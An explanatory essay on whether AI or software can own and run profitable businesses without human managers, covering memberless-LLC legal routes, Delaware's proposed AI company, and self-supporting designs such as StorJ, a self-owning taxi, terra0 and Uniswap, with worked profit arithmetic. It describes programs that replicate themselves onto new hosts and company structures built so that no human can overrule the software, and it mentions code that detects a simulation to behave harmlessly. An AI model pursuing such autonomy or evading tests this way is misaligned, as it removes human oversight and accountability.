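# Can AI Systems Own and Run Profitable Businesses Without Human Managers?

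## What it means for an algorithm to own and run a business

An autonomous business is one in which software makes all the decisions, whoever owns it. The narrower term "algorithmic entity" means a company or other legal entity that is controlled by an algorithm and not by any human. Legal theorists had the idea long before anyone could build one. In 1986 Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a widget maker called Personless Corporation, which buys back all its shares, dismisses its staff and hands management over to computers. According to Carla Reyes's retelling in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (2021), Dan-Cohen argued that the company's legal position would change very little. It could still enforce its contracts and property rights, and it would still have to do what it had promised.

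For Dan-Cohen, this was a thought experiment about the nature of corporations. People have since begun to try parts of it. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Holly Quinn, 2026) describes a small shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026, where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the human staff. (An agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a browser, email or a bank account.) Luna's shop and Personless Corporation can both be called "AI-run companies", but they differ in almost everything that matters to whether software can own a business and make it profitable.

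### Work, decisions and ownership

Software can do a firm's work, make its decisions, or own it, and any of these can happen without the others. In a warehouse where robots pick and pack every order, software does the work while human managers set the prices and human shareholders take the profit. In 2014, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described a nearly opposite arrangement, in which a program runs a network of vending machines. People install and refill the machines, and the program checks their work and pays them in Bitcoin. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) quotes the passage, in which Bayern treats human labour as one more input to production, like disk space.

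Owning a business means having the right to keep its profits and to sell or close it. A program that makes every decision in a shop does not own it if a person can take the shop's money and switch the program off.

*On the inevitability of the machine-owned enterprise* (James Stanley, 2017) combines work, decisions and ownership in a short story. A man runs an online business and automates as much of his own job as he can, then dies without leaving the business to anyone. The servers keep taking payments, providing the service and paying the hosting bill, and customers may notice nothing for years. No human works there or collects the profit, which is how Stanley defines a machine-owned enterprise.

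Stanley himself calls this a weak form of an algorithm owning and running a business, and both the running and the ownership are weak. Nobody makes decisions after the owner dies. The program applies rules that the owner chose while alive, and sooner or later something happens that those rules do not cover, such as an equipment failure, an official letter, or customer demand for a feature that did not exist when the owner wrote the code. Stanley notes that if an intruder takes over the servers, the business becomes the intruder's. The ownership is weak because in most legal systems a dead person's property passes to relatives or, if there are none, to the state, so the business belongs to itself only until someone claims it.

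He expected the first such enterprises to be online software services that take payment and buy hosting in Bitcoin, because an ordinary bank account ties the business to a person who must answer the bank's letters. He also thought that they would have little reason to exist in the legal system, and that doing so would be hard without a human to name as a director. Bayern had already argued the opposite on that last point.

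### A company with nobody in it

Bayern's route uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a common American business form. Its owners, called members, do not normally answer for its debts with their own money, and they write most of its internal rules themselves in a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
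2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as a particular piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company the machines that the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, and the company has no members left.

The company, not the software, is the legal person. It can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and its operating agreement gives legal effect to whatever the software decides. Bayern claims personhood only in this limited sense and leaves constitutional rights aside. The software can be as simple as a program that brokers cloud computing, provided a court could verify its states or outputs. It also needs some way to respond to a lawsuit, because a court can enter a default judgment against a company that fails to appear. Bayern suggests putting a lawyer on retainer at the start.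 Regulators keep all their usual powers over the company, and the state could still bring an action to dissolve it.

LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, took up the idea to warn against it, because he expected such companies to do best in crime. His definition of an algorithmic entity is the most useful one. An entity is algorithmic if an algorithm makes its decisions without human participation. A human may have written the algorithm but must no longer be able to modify it. A shop whose developers can rewrite the agent's instructions therefore doesn't qualify, even if they rarely do so. LoPucki also calls an entity "autonomous" if it controls itself instead of answering to owners or members, which includes some charities with a human board and no members. His use of the word concerns ownership, whereas an autonomous business is defined above by who makes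 the decisions.

Most of the legal argument has been about step 4. Matt Scherer, Bayern's main critic, argues that courts would not let an LLC continue after it loses its only member. He notes that New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons" and concludes that a company without members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that definitions do not override a statute's working provisions, and that this one applies "unless the context otherwise requires". A separate section of the same New York law allows for a company to survive the loss of its last member. Virginia's statute also addresses companies that have no members when they are formed.

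Bayern seems to have the stronger argument on the narrow point about definitions. But he acknowledges in a footnote that New York and the uniform act on which many states modelled their laws set a default time limit for appointing a new member, while Virginia does not. Allowing a company to exist for a while after losing its last member is very different from allowing it to operate without members permanently. LoPucki does not dispute Bayern's general conclusion, but he calls Bayern's reading of both the New York statute and the uniform act questionable.

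Bayern's more persuasive reply is that the founder can avoid the problem. Suppose the founder sets up two companies, A and B, gives each an operating agreement that defers to the software, makes each company a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company is now the other's only member, so no human owns either. LoPucki accepts that this works and calls the pair a dyad. His agreement is significant because he doubts the original version and fears the result.

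More crudely, a founder could sign up 1,000 scattered strangers as members, require 990 of them to agree before anyone can overrule the software, and pay 20 of them to vote no on everything. Four friends of the project could achieve much the same by requiring unanimity and privately promising not to interfere. In the simplest arrangement, the founder stays on as sole member and leaves the software alone. Bayern considers this fragile because the founder could, by default, rewrite the agreement at any time and take the money.

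Only one state has to allow this route, because American courts judge a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it was formed. A company that is valid in one state can therefore generally do business in the others.

### Where the law stood in 2026

Some legislatures have moved towards companies of this kind. Reyes wrote in 2021 that several states had recently changed their business law to accommodate businesses "operated entirely through computer code". The statutes Quinn mentions in 2026 are for businesses governed through blockchain software, which runs on a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Reyes cautions that people still choose the data, design the computation and decide how to use the output, and this applies to all of these businesses.

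Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, has proposed going further. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company" and let approved applicants test the form for 30 months in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with exemptions from some rules. John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, explain that an AI agent would manage the company's daily affairs. The company could hold property and go to court in its own name, but it could not engage in banking. Both writers advocate the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee that admits applicants, and Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the partnership behind the plan.

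The bill would create nearly the opposite of Bayern's company. Every AI company would have a single member, which must be an entity organized in Delaware. That member would have to show that both it and the AI company had adequate capital, and swear that it could terminate the agent. In return, the member would owe nothing for the company's debts unless it failed to fund the company or used it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. The software would make the decisions, but the member would own the company. By LoPucki's test this would probably not be an algorithmic entity, and it closely resembles the sole-member arrangement that Bayern thought fragile. For the state, that fragility is an advantage because someone can always stop the software.

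Critics object mainly to the liability shield. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* cites the University of Pennsylvania law professor David Hoffman, who worried about "outsourcing liability"; Patibanda-Sanchez answers that the aim is to define who bears liability. In October 2026 the chair of the US House oversight committee, James Comer, asked the governor for documents on the plan. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that he feared it could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill as of 19 November 2026. WHYY expected legislators to consider it in January.

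Other states have enacted laws denying that AI can be a legal person: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and five more states had bills pending that June. In September, a Kentucky legislator announced another bill, which would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability (Josh James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

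Such laws may not apply to Bayern's route. Utah's, according to Fox News, prohibits courts and government bodies from recognizing the personhood of AI, land, plants and bodies of water. In Bayern's arrangement, the legal person is an ordinary company whose internal contract refers to the software, so no court is asked to recognize the software as a person. A judge who disliked the arrangement might still cite the statute as a sign of what the legislature wanted.

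Under Ohio's pending House Bill 469, an AI system could not serve as an officer, director or manager of a company, or in a "similar role", and could not own or control property of any kind, according to the Ohio Legislature's analysis. Any appointment of an AI to a leadership post would be void. The *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, proposed in the Missouri House of Representatives, contains much the same provisions. These would probably apply to an operating agreement that hands every decision to software, at least if the company was formed in the state that enacted them. The internal affairs rule would be an obstacle to applying them to a company formed elsewhere.

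For other countries, the evidence is older and comes from scholars rather than from statutes written for the purpose. In 2017, Bayern and several co-authors published variants of his method for English, German and Swiss law. LoPucki went further and claimed that algorithms could lawfully have exclusive control of a large majority of entity forms in most countries. Neither claim shows how courts in those countries would rule today. More recently, Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre argued in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that granting personhood to advanced AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous.

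Self-ownership is therefore legally possible on paper, in at least some American states, if a founder is willing to give a business away. This does not mean the business could pay its bills in its first year.

### A test for profit

LoPucki was optimistic about the bills. He thought that a simple program on a computer costing a few hundred dollars might run a business like Bayern's vending machines and support itself within months. A business that had to adapt to changing circumstances would need far more; he put the price of a machine able to run a copy of Watson, IBM's question-answering system, at $500,000 to $1 million. These were guesses, made before agents of the present kind existed. To compare real ventures one needs the same accounts for each:

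profit = revenue − goods and delivery − winning customers − computing − fees and taxes − human help at market wages

The cost of winning customers includes advertising, discounts and free samples. The cost of computing includes the AI model as well as the servers, both counted at the price an outside customer would pay, even if the model's developer supplies it free. Taxes also count as a cost, because a company formed by Bayern's route is a legal person like any other company. Stanley, however, expected his machine-owned enterprise to pay no taxes because there would be nobody to tax.

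Human help means the work people do for an autonomous business, paid or unpaid, from stacking shelves to opening its bank account. The test prices each hour at what it would cost to hire someone for the job. Otherwise, an experiment in which three engineers step in to help the agent every afternoon could show the same profit as one in which the agent works alone.

Take an invented example. An agent sells printed posters online, one to a customer, and in a typical month its accounts look like this.

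| Item | Amount | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue: 200 posters at $20 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Printing and delivery: $11 each | −$2,200 | $1,800 |
| Advertising | −$900 | $900 |
| Payment fees and taxes | −$200 | $700 |
| Computing | −$450 | $250 |
| Human help: 12 hours at $30 | −$360 | −$110 |

The first four lines show a profit of $700 a month, before computing and human help. Computing takes most of that, leaving $250. Paying a friend of the project for the twelve hours spent on the bank's questions, a frozen advertising account and two angry customers would use up the rest. If the friend works for free, the shop's bank balance still grows by $250 a month, so a business can look healthy while it depends on unpaid work. Had the agent needed only four hours of help, the shop could have paid for them and made a profit of $130.

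On the same figures, the shop must sell 232 posters a month to break even, meaning that its revenue equals its costs. Each poster costs $11 to make and send, $4.50 in advertising and $1 in fees and taxes, which leaves $3.50 to put toward the $810 monthly bill for computing and help. Dividing 810 by 3.50 gives a little over 231. This estimate generously assumes that the extra customers cost no more to win than the first 200 and bring no extra work for the agent or the friend.

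A business is self-supporting when it earns enough to pay all its running costs, including computing, with no further money from outside. Donated labour counts as money from outside. The poster shop becomes self-supporting at 232 sales a month, but at that level it has nothing left over to repay its start-up costs. Suppose the founder put in $2,400 for the website, the designs and the first advertisements. At 260 sales a month, the shop makes a monthly profit of $100, so repaying the $2,400 without interest would take two years.

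Whether the shop has to return the $2,400 depends on who put it up and why. Stanley saw that an enterprise with no owner has no need to earn more than its expenses, and he concluded that it would undercut rivals that must earn profits for their owners. He also saw that no rational owner would automate a business in a way that gave up his own profits. LoPucki answers that people might start such businesses for reasons other than ownership. They might want to fund a cause after their death, or program the business to send surplus money to a relative or to themselves. A donor funding a cause can treat the $2,400 as spent, but a founder who wants it back needs the shop to make a profit. A shop that prices its posters exactly at cost, as Stanley imagined, will also have nothing in reserve when the printer raises its prices.

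## Storage and rentals: the first designs for self-supporting programs

Unlike a poster shop, which depends on a printer and a courier, a file-storage business needs only disk space and a network connection, and software can rent both over the internet. The earliest detailed design for a self-supporting program was for a business of this kind. It came out of a 2011 discussion on a Bitcoin forum, in which a user called julz pointed out that a program could now hold money in its own wallet, pay for its hosting and sell services. In *StorJ*, the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell (2011) turned the idea into a short, specific business plan.

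### The StorJ cycle

StorJ is a plain website where people share files. It would run like this:

1. A customer sends bitcoin and then a file. The payment must cover at least 24 hours of storage and one download.
2. The program deducts a charge for every day of storage and every byte transferred. When the balance drops below zero it blocks downloads, and if nobody tops up the balance it eventually deletes the file.
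3. Out of its revenue, the program pays the company that hosts it. It sets its prices from its own costs, so a copy on a cheap host can undercut a copy on an expensive one.
4. With any surplus, the program rents space from another hosting company and starts a copy of itself there.
5. The parent program tests the copy, sends it customers and takes a share of its profits. If the copy fails to pay or customers complain, the parent shuts it down and keeps the money.
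6. Once the copy has proved itself, the parent gives up control of it, and the copy begins the cycle on its own account.

Ordinary software could manage the first three steps in 2011. Counting bytes and deducting charges is simple arithmetic, and Maxwell noted that many of the hosts then accepting bitcoin already took orders and payments electronically. Step 4 was difficult because every host has its own way of signing up customers and setting up machines, and StorJ could not work out a new host's process by itself, "due to a lack of sufficiently powerful AI".

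Maxwell proposed that the program buy the knowledge from people by inviting bids for a script that installs it on a new host. Each bidder would also have to deposit more than the full cost of starting the copy, to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a copy costs $60 to start and the bidder deposits $100. A swindler who secretly runs the new host collects the $60 in hosting fees but loses the $100. An honest bidder gets the deposit back with interest once the copy has earned enough. The parent would also send the copy customers, which Maxwell gives as the reason to invest in StorJ rather than open a rival site.

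This protects the money only until the parent gives the copy control of its own wallet. A dishonest host can run the copy honestly until then, and afterwards read the wallet's keys off the disk. The Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* page, which generalises Maxwell's idea, proposes special chips that encrypt the keys so that even the machine's owner can't read them. Its contributors thought this secure enough for modest sums.

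The plan handles other matters of judgement similarly. StorJ can buy a new page design from a freelancer and test it by showing it to some visitors and the old design to others. It can also buy new code and try it in a simulation first, although Maxwell conceded that malicious code might detect the simulation and run harmlessly there. The Bitcoin Wiki proposes letting long-standing customers review and sign the code. StorJ has no manager, but it relies on the judgement of bidders, designers, programmers and customers. It pays most of them, so its accounts would record most of the human help it receives.

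Maxwell also thought that the program might order the papers to form a company through web forms. Its copies would become subsidiaries that technically belonged to their users, but the charter would give those users little authority. Maxwell's idea came three years before Bayern's proposal and resembles the version with 1,000 scattered members.

An AI model can now write an installation script, so the auction in step 4 may be unnecessary. The program would then pay for computing instead of paying a bidder, but it would lose the bidder's deposit as protection against a dishonest host.

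### The company with the same name

Five years after Maxwell's essay, Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire (2016), in *terra0*, could name no working program of this type, except perhaps computer viruses. By then the company Storj was selling storage. Storj started in 2014 and has raised $35.4 million, according to Blocks and Files' *Web 3 storage supplier Storj bought by Inveniam*. It splits customers' files into fragments, stores them on independent operators' machines, and pays the operators in its own digital token. An early Storj plan had a section headed "Automate everything, and remove the human".

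Storj still has human managers and staff. In October 2025 its chief executive announced its sale to Inveniam, a firm that handles data on private investments (Winegar, 2025, *Storj joins Inveniam to accelerate innovation*). StorageNewsletter reported that he would continue to run Storj and that its staff would stay. The newsletter's editors added that only a few of the more than 20 distributed storage companies on their list still existed.

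Storj was not self-supporting either. In a 2025 letter to its users, *A Follow-up on the New Minimum Usage Fee*, the company wrote that it was working toward profitability and raising capital, and that it wanted to stop relying on its token to fund operations. It wrote the letter to explain why it had to charge small customers at least $5 a month. About 80% of its paying customers spent less than that. They held under 5% of the data, brought in under 2% of the revenue, and cost the company more than they paid, even before counting staff time.

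The letter's most striking example is a customer who stored about 100 gigabytes (GB), paid $0.70 a month and cost Storj almost $160 a month. The company called this typical of its very small customers. Several people on its forum didn't believe it or thought it pointed to a billing fault, and the letter gives no breakdown. Storj does explain that such costs arise because every upload, download and deletion makes work for the servers that track the fragments, while the customer pays by the gigabyte.

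Maxwell's meter has the same gap. It counts days and bytes but not requests, so a customer who uploaded and deleted millions of tiny files would pay StorJ almost nothing. A charge per request would close the gap, but only if a person or program noticed the problem before StorJ ran out of money.

### The accounts of a small storage program

A hypothetical program buys 10 terabytes (TB), or 10,000 gigabytes (GB), of storage wholesale and resells it in small amounts. Storj's *Object Storage* price list, in force since July 2026, has a standard rate of $7 per TB a month, plus $7 for each TB downloaded. DigitalOcean's *Spaces Pricing* lists about the same monthly rate for "cold" storage, meant for rarely opened files, with a separate charge for retrieval. Upstash's *Pricing* lists a retail price of $0.02 per GB a month, or $20 per TB. The program also charges $20 per TB a month and passes on the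 cost of downloads without a markup. The other figures in this example are assumptions.

| Monthly cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wholesale storage: 10 TB at $7 | $70 |
| Server for the website and billing | $20 |
| Advertising | $20 |
| Payment fees and taxes | $10 |
| Cost before human help | $120 |
| Human help: 2 hours at $30 | $60 |
| Total | $180 |

The useful measure here is break-even occupancy, the share of the space that the program must sell to break even:

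break-even occupancy = total monthly cost ÷ revenue from full capacity

At full capacity, the program takes in $200 a month. Without human help, it costs $120 a month to run, so it breaks even at 60% full. With two hours of paid help, it has to be 90% full to break even. If an AI model could do the same work for $10 of computing, the break-even point would be 65%, which is a strong case for using one if it is reliable.

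If a large provider cuts its prices, the small program's revenue falls with the price it can charge, but its costs stay the same. IBM's *Flexible pricing*, for example, advertises up to 75% off one of its storage plans until the end of 2026, which lowers the price for new business to as little as $10 per TB a month.

| Retail price per TB | Revenue when full | Break-even, no human help | Break-even, 2 hours of help |
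|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $200 | 60% | 90% |
| $15 | $150 | 80% | 120% |
| $10 | $100 | 120% | 180% |

Above 100%, the program loses money even with every disk full. A customer with 100 GB may not qualify for IBM's lowest price, so the $15 row is perhaps more realistic. In that row, the program avoids a loss only if it needs almost no help.

IBM also includes downloads in its price. If the program did the same at $10 per terabyte, it would have $3 left after paying for storage, and each terabyte downloaded would cost it $7. It would lose money, even before its other expenses, if customers downloaded more than about 43% of their stored data in a month.

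These calculations assume that the program pays for all 10 TB whether or not customers fill them, as it would on a rented server. Storj bills only for storage in use, which suits a new program with few customers. On Storj, the program earns $13 on each terabyte it sells at $20, and needs to sell about 8.5 TB to cover its other $110 of costs. At a price of $10, it earns $3 per terabyte and needs to sell almost 37 TB. If the average customer stores 100 GB, the program needs 85 customers at the higher price and 367 at the lower one. Two hours of help a month gives each customer about a minute and a half in the first case and less than 20 seconds in the second.

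Maxwell's opening offer, one day of storage, would lose money at these prices. A one-gigabyte file kept for a day at the retail rate earns about $0.0007. Storj charges for at least 30 days even if the customer deletes the file sooner, so the program would pay $0.007, ten times what it took in. To avoid that loss, it would have to sell storage by the month.

Suppliers can also raise their prices. Storj's older customers used to pay $4 per TB, according to Storj's *Object Storage* page on its legacy plan. At that price, the invented program would break even at 75% with help, compared with 90% now. Storj's *Pricing change FAQs for customers and partners* attributes the increase partly to AI using up storage capacity across the industry.

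The way Storj changed its price might have harmed a self-supporting program more than the price itself. In June 2026, Storj's *Important Update* told the operators of its storage machines that the minimum monthly charge would rise to $50. By mid-July, the minimum on its price list was $5. Customers in the European Union had to opt in to the new prices by 30 July, or Storj would freeze their accounts the next day and delete them 45 days later. A program that could pay invoices but not read a notice would have lost every file its customers had stored with it. Maxwell foresaw that a change at the host might cut a program off, and he proposed that it move its wallet and data to hosts where earlier copies had survived for a long time. But the program would have to learn of the change in time to move. A fixed program like the one in Maxwell's essay could not do that, though an AI agent that reads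 its email probably could.

### Illegal files and lost data

Storj says that small accounts cause costs out of proportion to their size, including the costs of dealing with fraud and abuse and of keeping malware and illegal material out of the links that customers share. Maxwell's service would attract more of these problems than most, because it takes anonymous payment from strangers, and he suggested that it might run on Tor, a network that hides a website's location.

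He wrote about the law mainly as a protection for StorJ, whose users and investors could go to court if somebody defrauded it. He didn't discuss what would happen if somebody sued StorJ, or if the police asked it to remove a file. If the program ran inside a company of Bayern's type, the company would be the defendant and could pay no more than it owned. Without a company, the complaint would most likely go to the hosting firm, which can close the account, or to whoever started the program, if anyone could find them.

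Removal requests are also hard to handle by rule. If the program ignores them, its host will probably drop it. If it deletes every file that anyone complains about, a rival can empty the store by sending complaints. Someone or something has to judge whether each complaint is genuine, and for an 85-customer business that alone could easily take up the two monthly hours of help.

When full, the program in the example makes a profit of $20 a month after paying for help, so compensating a customer who lost $1,000 worth of work would take more than four years of profit. Keeping a second copy of everything with another supplier at $7 per TB would guard against a frozen account, but it adds $70 to the monthly costs, bringing them to $250, which is more than the program can earn at $20 per TB. It could charge more for safer storage, but then it would have to persuade customers to trust it over a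 large company.

### A car that owns itself

Mike Hearn, a former Google engineer who also worked on Bitcoin, applied the same design to a physical object, a taxi that owns itself. He told the BBC in 2015 (*Could driverless cars own themselves?*) that the taxi was a thought experiment, and he was not trying to build one.

In Hearn's design, a passenger's phone posts a journey on an online market called Tradenet. Nearby driverless cars bid for it, and the phone picks one by price, quality and record of completed rides. The car uses its fares to pay for fuel, insurance and maintenance, and to hire programmers who improve its software. It tries each update on half its pick-ups before adopting it. When demand falls, a car can park itself for a while or move to another city, and if it runs out of money it is sent for salvage. Hearn wanted the cars to charge low fares and keep only a small profit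 for emergencies.

They would multiply by pooling their leftover money and ordering a new car from a factory. The new car would pay its "parents" a share of its profits until it had repaid what Hearn called a birth loan. The low fares make this slow. If a car costs $40,000 and each one has $200 a month to spare, ten cars could buy an eleventh after 20 months, but the eleventh would need more than 16 years to repay them, and by then it would probably be scrap. When cars price close to cost, their fares have to cover wear too, or the fleet will eventually disappear.

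David Bailey, a car industry specialist at Aston Business School, told the BBC that he couldn't see self-owning cars happening, because large fleets would outcompete them by buying and operating cars more cheaply. Hearn himself expected companies such as Google and Uber to dominate. But self-owning cars could gain some of a fleet's advantages by buying together, as they already do when they order a new car.

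### A forest that sells its own timber

The *terra0* white paper quotes Maxwell and Hearn and applies their idea to land. Seidler and colleagues, then at the Berlin University of the Arts, designed a forest that sells permission to cut down its trees and uses the money to buy itself from its founders.

The founders buy the land and sign it over to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money by fixed rules. In return they get tokens, which work as a debt the forest owes them. Every six months, separate software uses satellite pictures to estimate the number, age and condition of the trees, then calculates how much timber can be cut without shrinking the forest. The contract sells licences to fell that amount. Buyers cut and remove the trees themselves, so the forest doesn't have to hire anyone. As money comes in, the contract buys back the founders' tokens, and once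 it holds them all, the forest has no other owner. Even in this simplest version, the founders have to adjust the software by hand when the forest buys more land.

The paper uses the example of one hectare of middle-aged spruce, which costs €10,000. It yields up to 10 cubic metres of wood a year, worth €30 each. At €300 a year, the forest would pay for itself in about 33 years. The paper describes this as a simplified example that leaves out the rising value of the trees as they age. The example also leaves out running costs. If satellite pictures, a server, taxes and insurance came to €100 a year, repayment would take 50 years. If the founders charged 3% interest, the interest would take up the whole €300 every year and the forest would never own itself.

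According to Outland, a real forest proved too complex for the plan, so the group first tried the idea on plants in art installations. In 2025 it acquired two plots of woodland at Reesdorf, near Berlin. The *Autonomous Forest* page of the LAS Art Foundation, the project's sponsor, describes an ordinary German association with a board and members who pay €50 a year. Supporters who buy a digital artwork can also join a council that votes on what the board should do.

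Peaster (2025) reports in *The New Autonomous Forest Experiment on Ethereum* that the association is the legal owner. He also explains that the project has reversed its aim and now aims to take the forest out of the market altogether, paying for land by selling the artworks. It therefore depends on outside money and has human managers. The legal form alone took several years of work, according to the description of *Building a DAO Within German Law*, a talk by Seidler (2026), one of the founders.

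### What a rental involves

Storage, taxi rides and felling licences all let a customer use something that the business keeps. terra0 also sells the wood, but the buyer still has to enter the land, fell the trees and leave the rest undamaged. Any business like this goes through roughly the same seven steps, which the three designs cover unevenly.

| Step | StorJ | Hearn's car | terra0 |
|---|---|---|---|
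| Booking | Customer uploads a file | Cars bid for the journey | Buyer chooses an amount of wood |
| Payment | Bitcoin, in advance | Digital currency | Digital currency |
| Access | Download from the site | Car comes to the passenger | Buyer enters the forest and fells trees |
| Inspection | Software tests of each copy | Record of completed rides | Satellite pictures twice a year |
| Damage | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure |
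| Repair | Move to another host | Car pays for maintenance | Trees grow back |
| Insurance | None | Car pays for a policy | None |

Software handles booking, payment and access well today because all three can happen without anyone looking at the thing being rented. An app can take a robotaxi booking and the fare, and a parcel locker or self-storage unit with an electronic lock can open for a customer who has the right code. But these steps don't show what condition the last customer left the vehicle, locker or unit in.

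The designs are least developed on inspection and damage. Paul Seidler says in The Elysian's *A self governing forest by terra0* that one of the first questions is always what the forest would do if someone cut down a tree. A satellite picture taken months later might show a gap, but not who made it. A taxi has the same problem several times a day. A camera can probably detect a suitcase on the back seat, and perhaps a stain. Somebody then has to clean the seat, and deciding whether the last passenger made the stain and should be charged for it means weighing that person's word against a picture.

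A driverless car may still need a good deal of paid work from cleaners, mechanics, people who charge the cars and remote staff who help stranded ones. At $30 an hour, each minute of this work per ride adds 50 cents to the ride's cost, so the figure to request from a robotaxi company is its total staff time per paid ride.

Bailey's objection is strong because some of that work requires someone to be on call all the time. Keeping one person available at all hours costs $30 an hour for 720 hours, or $21,600 a month. A single car can't pay that, but split across 500 cars it is about $43 each. Self-owning cars could jointly pay a call centre to look after them, much as members of a taxi association share a dispatcher, but they would then depend on a company whose human managers could raise the fee or drop them.

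### Why these services looked easy

The Bitcoin Wiki says a program should start with computing services because sellers offer them in standard units, such as gigabytes of disk and seconds of processor time, so software can compare offers and switch suppliers without understanding much. The storage program benefits from this when it buys. But its customers can compare prices just as easily, which makes storage one of the hardest things to earn a margin on and is why a single price cut can take the program from 60% to 120%.

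General demand for storage doesn't bring customers to a particular service, though Maxwell expected a well-built file service to need no maintenance and to be "always in demand". Storj spent years offering free or cheap accounts in the hope that users would recommend it to their employers, and could not identify one lasting customer who came that way. In the example, a customer with 100 GB contributes $1.30 a month after the cost of storage. If it takes $10 of advertising to win each customer (the acquisition cost), the program recovers that in about eight months, or in nearly three years at the lower price of $10 per TB.

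Digital money has held up better as a reason. It removes the need for a bank account and spares the business from card disputes. A reply on the forum page of Storj's *Important Update* put the fee for one dispute at $15, as much as three $5 customers pay in a month. Storj waives its minimum charge for accounts that pay in USDC, a digital token tied to the dollar. But paying in tokens can be inconvenient for customers. One person with a few terabytes of family backups wrote on the Storj forum that buying tokens every month was not worth the effort when every competitor could charge a card.

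Using experiments in place of judgement, as StorJ does when it tests a new design without understanding it, requires a lot of customers. To tell reliably whether a new page has raised the share of visitors who buy from 3% to 4%, a business has to show each version to about 5,300 people, which would take more than ten months on a site with 1,000 visitors a month. The problem is worse for Hearn's cars, because an update that causes one extra crash in 100,000 rides would almost certainly pass a trial on half of one car's pick-ups.

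Hearn, like Stanley, expected ownerless businesses to undercut ordinary companies. They do have a price advantage, but it is small. If an owner would normally take a tenth of the revenue, the storage program can skip that share and charge $18 per TB where its rival charges $20. That is still well above IBM's lowest advertised price of $10.

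## Trading platforms and agents that hold their own money

When a program rents its own server, whoever runs the server can switch it off or copy the keys to the program's wallet. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, looked for a way around this in *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation* (2013). He wrote that machines had spent two centuries replacing workers at the bottom of companies while the managers stayed, and he wanted to replace the managers first. His "decentralized autonomous corporation", or DAC, is a set of fixed rules that runs on many people's computers at once. It earns revenue, pays people for tasks it can't do, and finds its own hardware.

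To stop any one host from stealing the money, Buterin suggested splitting the wallet's key among 1,000 computers, so that any 501 of them could sign a payment but no smaller group could. The work grows with the cube of the number of computers, so 10 computers need about 1,000 steps and 1,000 need about a billion. He therefore wanted to run only a small core of rules this way and leave the harder thinking to outside contractors. On Ethereum, which opened in 2015, the computers that keep the ledger all run the same program and check each other's results. This is safe, but it makes every step so expensive that Ethereum suits only short, simple rules.

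Buterin (2014), in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, summed up the idea as "automation at the center, humans at the edges". He took his definition of a decentralized autonomous corporation (DAC) from the developer Daniel Larimer, under which a DAC also pays dividends to its shareholders. Buterin recognized that fixed rules depend on honest information. If the people who supply a DAC's data collude, they can make it pay them all its money for computing they never provide.

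Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Companies Start To Run Themselves?* predicted that a profitable automated company was only a matter of time, and repeated the journalist David Morris's example of a bike-rental DAC that hires its own mechanics. That company would need a truthful report of every flat tyre, whereas an exchange for digital tokens needs hardly any reports because the blockchain records exactly what it holds.

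### How Uniswap sets a price

Uniswap is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum through which people swap one token for another. In its second version, released in 2020, each pair of tokens has its own pool. Depositors put equal values of both tokens into the pool, and traders swap with the pool instead of with each other. One rule sets the price:

x · y = k

Here x and y are the amounts of the two tokens in the pool, and k is a number that no trade may reduce.

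For example, a pool might hold 100 ether, Ethereum's own currency, and 200,000 digital dollars. The price is then 200,000 ÷ 100, or $2,000 per ether, and k is 20,000,000. A trader now pays in $10,000.

1. The contract sets aside a fee of 0.3%, or $30, and applies the rule to the other $9,970.
2. With 209,970 dollars in the pool, keeping k at 20,000,000 requires 20,000,000 ÷ 209,970 = 95.252 ether.
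3. The contract pays the trader the difference, 4.748 ether, at an average price of $2,106.
4. The $30 fee joins the pool, which now holds 95.252 ether and $210,000. The price for the next trader starts at about $2,205.

A larger order would have pushed the price up further. If other exchanges still charge $2,000, somebody will buy ether there and sell it to the pool until the prices roughly match. The pool needs no staff to update its price, because traders correct it whenever they can profit by doing so.

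That money comes from the depositors. Suppose the pool starts again with its original holdings and the price elsewhere rises to $2,420. Traders buy ether from the pool until it holds 90.91 ether and $220,000, worth $440,000 together. If the depositors had kept their 100 ether and $200,000, they would have $442,000, or $2,000 more. The pool has to handle about $667,000 of trades to earn back that $2,000 in fees.

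### Where the fee goes

The $30 stays in the pool and belongs to the depositors, so someone who supplied a tenth of the tokens gains $3. The program keeps nothing. The pool is self-supporting only in the trivial sense that it has no costs to cover, because each trader pays the Ethereum network for the computing that the trade uses. It can therefore stay open without customers for as long as Ethereum runs, whereas a storage program without customers soon runs out of money.

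Nobody can change the code of a version 2 pool, but holders of a token called UNI can vote to change one setting, which diverts a sixth of the fee ($5 of the $30 in the example). In December 2025 they voted to do this and to use the proceeds to take UNI out of circulation, which benefits the remaining holders much as a share buyback benefits a company's remaining shareholders. Uniswap has therefore moved closer to Larimer's idea of a DAC, with people as the shareholders.

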